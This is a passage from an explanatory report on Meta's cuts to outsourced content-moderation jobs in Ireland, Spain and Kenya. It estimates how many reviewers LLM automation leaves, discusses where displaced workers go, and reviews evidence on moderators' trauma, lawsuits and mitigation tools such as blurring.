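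The case also tests how separate Meta is from its vendors. FIST argues that Meta and the vendor formed a "corporate network", while Meta's lawyer called their relationship "purely commercial". An American judge rejected a similar argument from Facebook when moderators sued over their working conditions. If FIST wins, it could be harder for Meta, at least in Spain, to leave the vendor to deal with the consequences of a cancelled contract.

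The table lists the cuts at vendors and how far a source connects each one to AI.

| Vendor | Date | Jobs | Reason given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telus, Barcelona | April 2025 | 2,062 | Meta moved the work elsewhere | Another cause |
| Covalen, Dublin | November 2025 | about 300 | Covalen: changing demand | Made by the union |
| Covalen, Dublin | April 2026 | about 700 proposed | Covalen: "business conditions"; Eurofound: Meta's plan to use vendors less | Made by the union; suggested by Meta's reply |
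| Accenture, Ireland | By May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Unexplained |
| Genpact, Ireland | By May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Unexplained |

The Kenyans whose data-labelling contract Meta ended in February 2026 did work that supports AI models, so their case does not show that a model had replaced moderators. Most of the Covalen workers whose jobs were at risk two months later also did this kind of work.

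The explanations can also overlap. The French journalist Dan Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that platforms are betting on AI while moving some of the work to cheaper countries. A company that expects to soon need fewer reviewers has little reason to keep paying for its most expensive sites, even if a model can't yet do the work. AI then affects when a site closes, but people in another country still do the reviewing.

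Meta's reviewer count for EU languages recently fell by about 1,800. The known redundancies at Covalen account for only about 500 of that fall, even if the count had included everyone in Covalen's first round and all the non-annotators in its second. Many of the others may have worked in Latin America, on Meta's Spanish- and Portuguese-language teams. They could have lost their jobs in small groups, left without being replaced, or moved to other clients' projects.

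### How many people would still be needed?

Suppose a platform sends vendors one million posts a week, and each review takes 60 seconds. If a moderator spends 30 hours a week reviewing, the work requires about 556 people. Then an LLM starts doing 90% of the reviews. The remaining 100,000 are the hard ones and take 180 seconds each. The platform also audits 1% of the LLM's 900,000 decisions, and two people each spend 180 seconds on every audited decision.

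| Work | Hours a week | People |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 1,000,000 reviews | 16,667 | 556 |
| After: 100,000 hard reviews | 5,000 | 167 |
| After: 9,000 audits by two people | 900 | 30 |
| After: total | 5,900 | 197 |

Automating 90% of the reviews therefore cuts the number of people by 65%, but the size of the cut depends heavily on how much checking the platform is willing to pay for. If it audited 10% of the LLM's decisions instead of 1%, it would need about 467 people, and the cut would be only 16%. If users appealed 2% of the LLM's decisions and a person spent three minutes on each appeal, that would add 30 people to the original 197.

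The same method shows how LLMs could have taken over half of Meta's review requests while its reviewer count for EU languages fell by only 23%. Suppose the easier half of the million reviews takes 30 seconds each and the harder half 90 seconds. If an LLM takes over the easier half, the harder half is enough work for about 417 people. Auditing 1% of the LLM's decisions brings the total to 433, or 22% fewer than before. The review times are invented, so the close match is partly luck, but the example shows that the two figures are compatible.

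The reviewers still needed may not work for vendors. Meta has said it wants to strengthen its own specialised teams. If the invented platform hired 197 specialists and ended its vendor contracts, all 556 vendor jobs would go, even though the number of reviewers would fall by only 65%. Spread evenly over 80 languages, 197 people is between two and three per language, too few to cover nights, weekends and holidays. The platform would have to employ more people than the calculation suggests, or leave some languages to the LLM for much of the week.

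### Where the workers go

There is little direct evidence about what former Meta moderators do next. Covalen found other work for about a quarter of the people in its first round of cuts, but by late May it had done so for fewer than 3% of those in the second. The share may have fallen because the second round was larger and affected newer staff, or because Covalen had already filled most of its vacancies. In the first round, workers with sought-after European languages had the best chance of getting other work. An annotator who works only in English probably has fewer options inside the company.

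Meta's six-month rule restricts moderators from moving to other vendors, which would be their most obvious employers. The union's organiser, John Bohan, said recruiters approach redundant workers from Covalen and Accenture, then turn them down after learning that they worked on a Meta contract. Some people reportedly had job offers withdrawn. Industry sources told The Irish Times that such rules are standard and that a vendor can still hire these workers for another client's projects. The union replied that much of the available work is for Meta.

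The rule may exist to stop vendors from poaching each other's trained staff, but that is a poor reason to apply it to people whose employer no longer wants them. Someone on €32,000 a year would lose €16,000 in wages over six months without work, more than five times the legal minimum redundancy payment after two years' service. Meta could waive the rule for redundant workers with little obvious downside, and vendors could then hire people who already know Meta's policies.

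Moderators cannot easily move to other platforms. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in moderation and safety teams. According to Israel, TikTok had also dismissed 300 moderation and safety workers in London in August 2025, shortly after cuts affecting 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. Former Covalen moderators may therefore be competing for jobs with similarly experienced people from TikTok, and perhaps with some of Meta's own former staff.

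The evidence from the wider Irish job market is less clear. Employment in information and communication fell by 20,300, or 10.7%, in the year to early 2026, but programmers and consultants accounted for most of the drop. Dermot O'Leary, chief economist at the stockbroker Goodbody, told RTÉ that this could partly reflect the end of a pandemic hiring boom, and employment in the sector was still a third higher than before the pandemic. In a survey by the recruitment site IrishJobs, 56% of IT and telecoms employers said they had increased hiring over the previous six months. That may not help many moderators, since almost half of employers across all sectors had cut entry-level and graduate jobs.

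Former moderators who speak several languages and know how online platforms work could also move into customer service. But a joint study by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute and Department of Finance lists customer service clerks among the workers most likely to lose jobs to AI. It estimates that AI could displace about 7% of all jobs in Ireland in the short to medium term. The forecast covers whole occupations, so it doesn't show how many former moderators will find work.

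Migrant workers have less time to find another job. Many Covalen employees were in Ireland on visas, and the union said quite a few had recently paid to renew them. During the January strike, workers complained that Covalen had offered no help with permits to the many Asian staff losing their jobs. One employee told The Journal in May that many colleagues had not paid enough social insurance to qualify for state support. Workers in that position might have to leave the country if they had to wait six months to work on another Meta project.

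## Does automation spare people harmful work?

Automation probably reduces the total amount of violent and abusive material that people have to look at. The remaining jobs may still become more harmful, and automation does not help people who are already ill from the work.

For moderators, the best argument for Meta's plan is that a model can review the same video of a killing repeatedly without being harmed. Users keep uploading altered copies of such videos, and someone may have to review each copy that the matching software misses. Repetitive reviews of graphic material are among the tasks Meta has given to AI. If the work makes people ill, it could be worth using a model even where it is slightly less accurate than a person.

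### How harmful is the work?

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% had scores associated with clinical depression. Earlier anonymous online surveys had found higher rates, 35% and 48%, perhaps because moderators harmed by the job were more likely to respond.

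Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it even less often. The two less exposed groups therefore barely differed. If exposure causes the distress, reducing it from daily to weekly might bring most of the benefit of ending it. But the survey cannot establish the cause, because people who are already unwell may find more posts distressing. The job also suits some people. Half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

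A study by the vendor TaskUs is more reassuring. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 people at the company whose main duties included reviewing highly graphic material. TaskUs offered them resilience training during paid hours. During roughly their first year, their average score for secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering) stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, while burnout rose slightly.

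All the researchers worked for TaskUs, the study had no comparison group, and the company screens applicants for psychological risk. Only 131 of the 311 participants completed the third survey. Their stress score at the start averaged 20.2, compared with 21.8 for the other 180, as calculated from the published averages. People under more stress may therefore have been more likely to leave or stop responding, although some had joined too late for a third survey and the gap could be chance.

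A year may also be too short to see the full effect. Cook (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, asked over 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented text posts and tested whether pleasant images could help. The images did little to reduce stress, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the more negative their experience was.

The worst figures come from Nairobi, where the vendor Sama reviewed Facebook posts from 2019 to 2023. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that 81% of the 144 Sama moderators who had a clinical assessment had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). These diagnoses are part of the evidence in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, and people who sue over an injury are more likely than their colleagues to have one. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*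 reports 185 claimants. Even if the 144 were all claimants and none of the other 41 had such symptoms, the share among claimants would still be 63%.

The working conditions may explain part of the difference from the other studies. Some of the Kenyan claimants said they watched horrific content for eight hours a day, earned about $414 a month and got little counselling. Many then lost their jobs and work permits, which could have made their symptoms worse. The 81% figure is therefore a poor estimate for moderators in Dublin or Manila, but it suggests how severe the harm can be when people review horrific content for low pay and with little support.

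Courts have rarely had to decide whether moderation causes mental illness. Facebook settled with American moderators for $52 million in 2020, before a court could rule on the question. Spence and DeMarco note that a Spanish court did attribute one moderator's mental illness to the work. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (2024), by the Barcelona psychiatrists Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, describes a moderator with PTSD. This single case shows that the illness can occur but can't establish how common it is.

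### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay and inadequate mental health support. Meta closed the Nairobi hub in January 2023, and 183 moderators sued in March over their dismissal. They said Meta had told its next vendor, Majorel, not to hire them.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that one judge held that Meta was the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Facebook's software. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases go ahead.

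The moderators' cases have moved slowly. The labour court postponed rulings planned for 12 February 2026, Capital FM (2026) reported. In April, more than three years after the moderators sued, the court was still gathering evidence. It ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

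In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama was closing down and liquidating its assets. If the moderators win and Sama cannot pay, their compensation may depend on whether the court holds Meta responsible too. Another 30 former moderators are suing the two companies for 3.6 billion shillings over trauma and exploitation, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). That is 120 million shillings each, or 2,000 times the monthly pay of 60,000 shillings that moderators described to ABC News.

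Meta's clearest obligation to care for former moderators came from a Kenyan judge, who in June 2023 ordered it, as an interim measure, to provide "medical, psychiatric, and psychological care". Mediation then failed, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. A former moderator wrote in Tech Policy Press' *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor* that Meta had ignored its defeats in court. The writer still had trouble sleeping, and former colleagues were still waiting for their pay.

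Meta's 2026 plan included no new promise of care for vendors' former staff, and the March announcement did not mention their health. In April, Meta told The Journal that it was "approaching this transformation thoughtfully". *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation unconnected with Meta's Oversight Board, called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms.

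### Where the exposure goes

Annotators also work with disturbing material, including abusive prompts that test a model's safeguards. Sama workers in Nairobi reported lasting trauma after labelling graphic sexual and violent text for ChatGPT's safety systems, according to the AI Incident Database. Moving someone from moderation to annotation may therefore change the format of the material without making it much easier to bear.

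Some annotation work is intrusive rather than violent. Workers at Sama who reviewed material from Meta's smart glasses said they saw people naked, having sex or using the bathroom, some of whom did not know the glasses were recording. Meta then ended the contract.

AI can also do part of this testing. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content to make AI safer, discusses tools that automate red-teaming, but notes doubts about how many kinds of harm these tools find and how much they reduce people's exposure.

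Some of the exposure may move to the police. If nobody at Meta opens a suspected child abuse image, an investigator may be the first person to look at it. Meta reviewers who check these images first could spare investigators some false alarms, but they would also have to view the real abuse.

Automation can reduce total exposure to severe posts while increasing exposure per worker. In a hypothetical example, a platform has 100 reviewers who each check 500 posts a day. One post in ten is severe, so each reviewer sees 50 severe posts a day. An LLM then takes over 90% of the posts, including 4,000 of the 5,000 severe ones. The share of severe posts among those left for people doubles to 20%, so a reviewer who still checks 500 posts a day sees 100 severe ones.

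| Situation | Severe items people see each day | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the LLM | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |
| With the LLM, reviewers work at the same speed | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| With the LLM, each post takes three times as long | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| As in the row above, plus 10 annotators who each see 100 severe items | 2,000 | 40 | 50 |

Total exposure falls by 60–80%, but exposure per person can double, fall by a third or stay the same. In the last row, each annotator sees three times as many severe items as each reviewer, which the average doesn't show. Meta has not published figures that would show which row is closest to its own operation.

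Meta's plan could raise or lower the remaining reviewers' exposure to disturbing material. Ambiguous posts, such as a sarcastic comment or a reclaimed slur, may take a long time to judge but often aren't graphic. But Meta also wants people to handle account appeals and reports to law enforcement, which can involve child abuse material. A team that handles only those cases could see far worse material than a general moderator does now.

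The platform could limit this by rotating people. If 150 employees each spent one day a week on the work of the 30 reviewers and the other four days on something harmless, nobody would see severe posts daily. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that this could help, though more people would see some severe material.

### Blurring, greyscale and text

Software can also make the material less vivid. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises research in which greying and blurring images led to more positive emotional responses without reducing moderation accuracy. In another study, moderators could blur an image and reveal only what they needed to see, which reduced their distress. Moderators also found that a cartoon effect reduced negative emotions when they watched unpleasant videos.

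Blurring can also hide the detail a moderator needs to judge an image. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that moderators often cannot tell what a blurred image shows. A blurred wound, for example, could come from a war crime, surgery or film make-up. Letting moderators uncover part of the image addresses this, but they may need to uncover the most in the hardest cases, which are also the ones platforms are most likely to leave to people.

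*AURA* lists other measures that researchers have studied, including muting the sound, hiding faces, controlling the speed of a video and playing Tetris immediately after viewing. Most are cheap and could help annotators as well as moderators, but none shortens a shift or reduces the number of posts a worker reviews during it.

Text summaries go further, because a moderator may not have to watch the video at all. ByteDance's video captions could serve this purpose, but the company built them to find violations, so its use of them is not evidence that they protect moderators. A moderator who relies on a caption will also repeat its mistakes. Reading can be harmful too, as the Nairobi annotators' reports about ChatGPT suggest. *HateBuffer* modifies hateful text to soften it before a moderator reads it.

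Counselling has a mixed record. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress overall. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. If a vendor provides counselling but also threatens to dismiss workers over their quality scores, few may speak freely to a counsellor.

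### What moderators have asked for

Moderators' organisations have mostly asked for safer and better-paid jobs rather than fewer jobs. In May 2023, more than 150 people who worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI projects formed Africa's first content moderators' union to defend their rights and improve their working conditions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*. Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by a data worker, traces the union's origins to problems at Sama. Motaung's lawsuit likewise seeks much stronger mental health support, similar to what Facebook offers employees in other countries.

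In Barcelona, the union FIST wants the Telus moderators rehired, even though some of them had sued over the psychological effects of the work, as The Straits Times reported. In Ireland, the CWU has focused on severance and re-employment. The union's Ian McArdle told The Journal that tech workers were "losing their livelihoods to fund the shifting priorities of tech giants".

These positions are compatible with evidence that the work is harmful. A moderator who loses the job loses the wage, and perhaps a work permit and access to counselling, while any existing trauma remains. Automation could meet the unions' demands if platforms used it to reduce exposure without dismissing people. If the invented platform kept all 100 reviewers and shared the remaining severe posts equally, each would see 10 a day instead of 50, but the platform would save almost nothing on wages.
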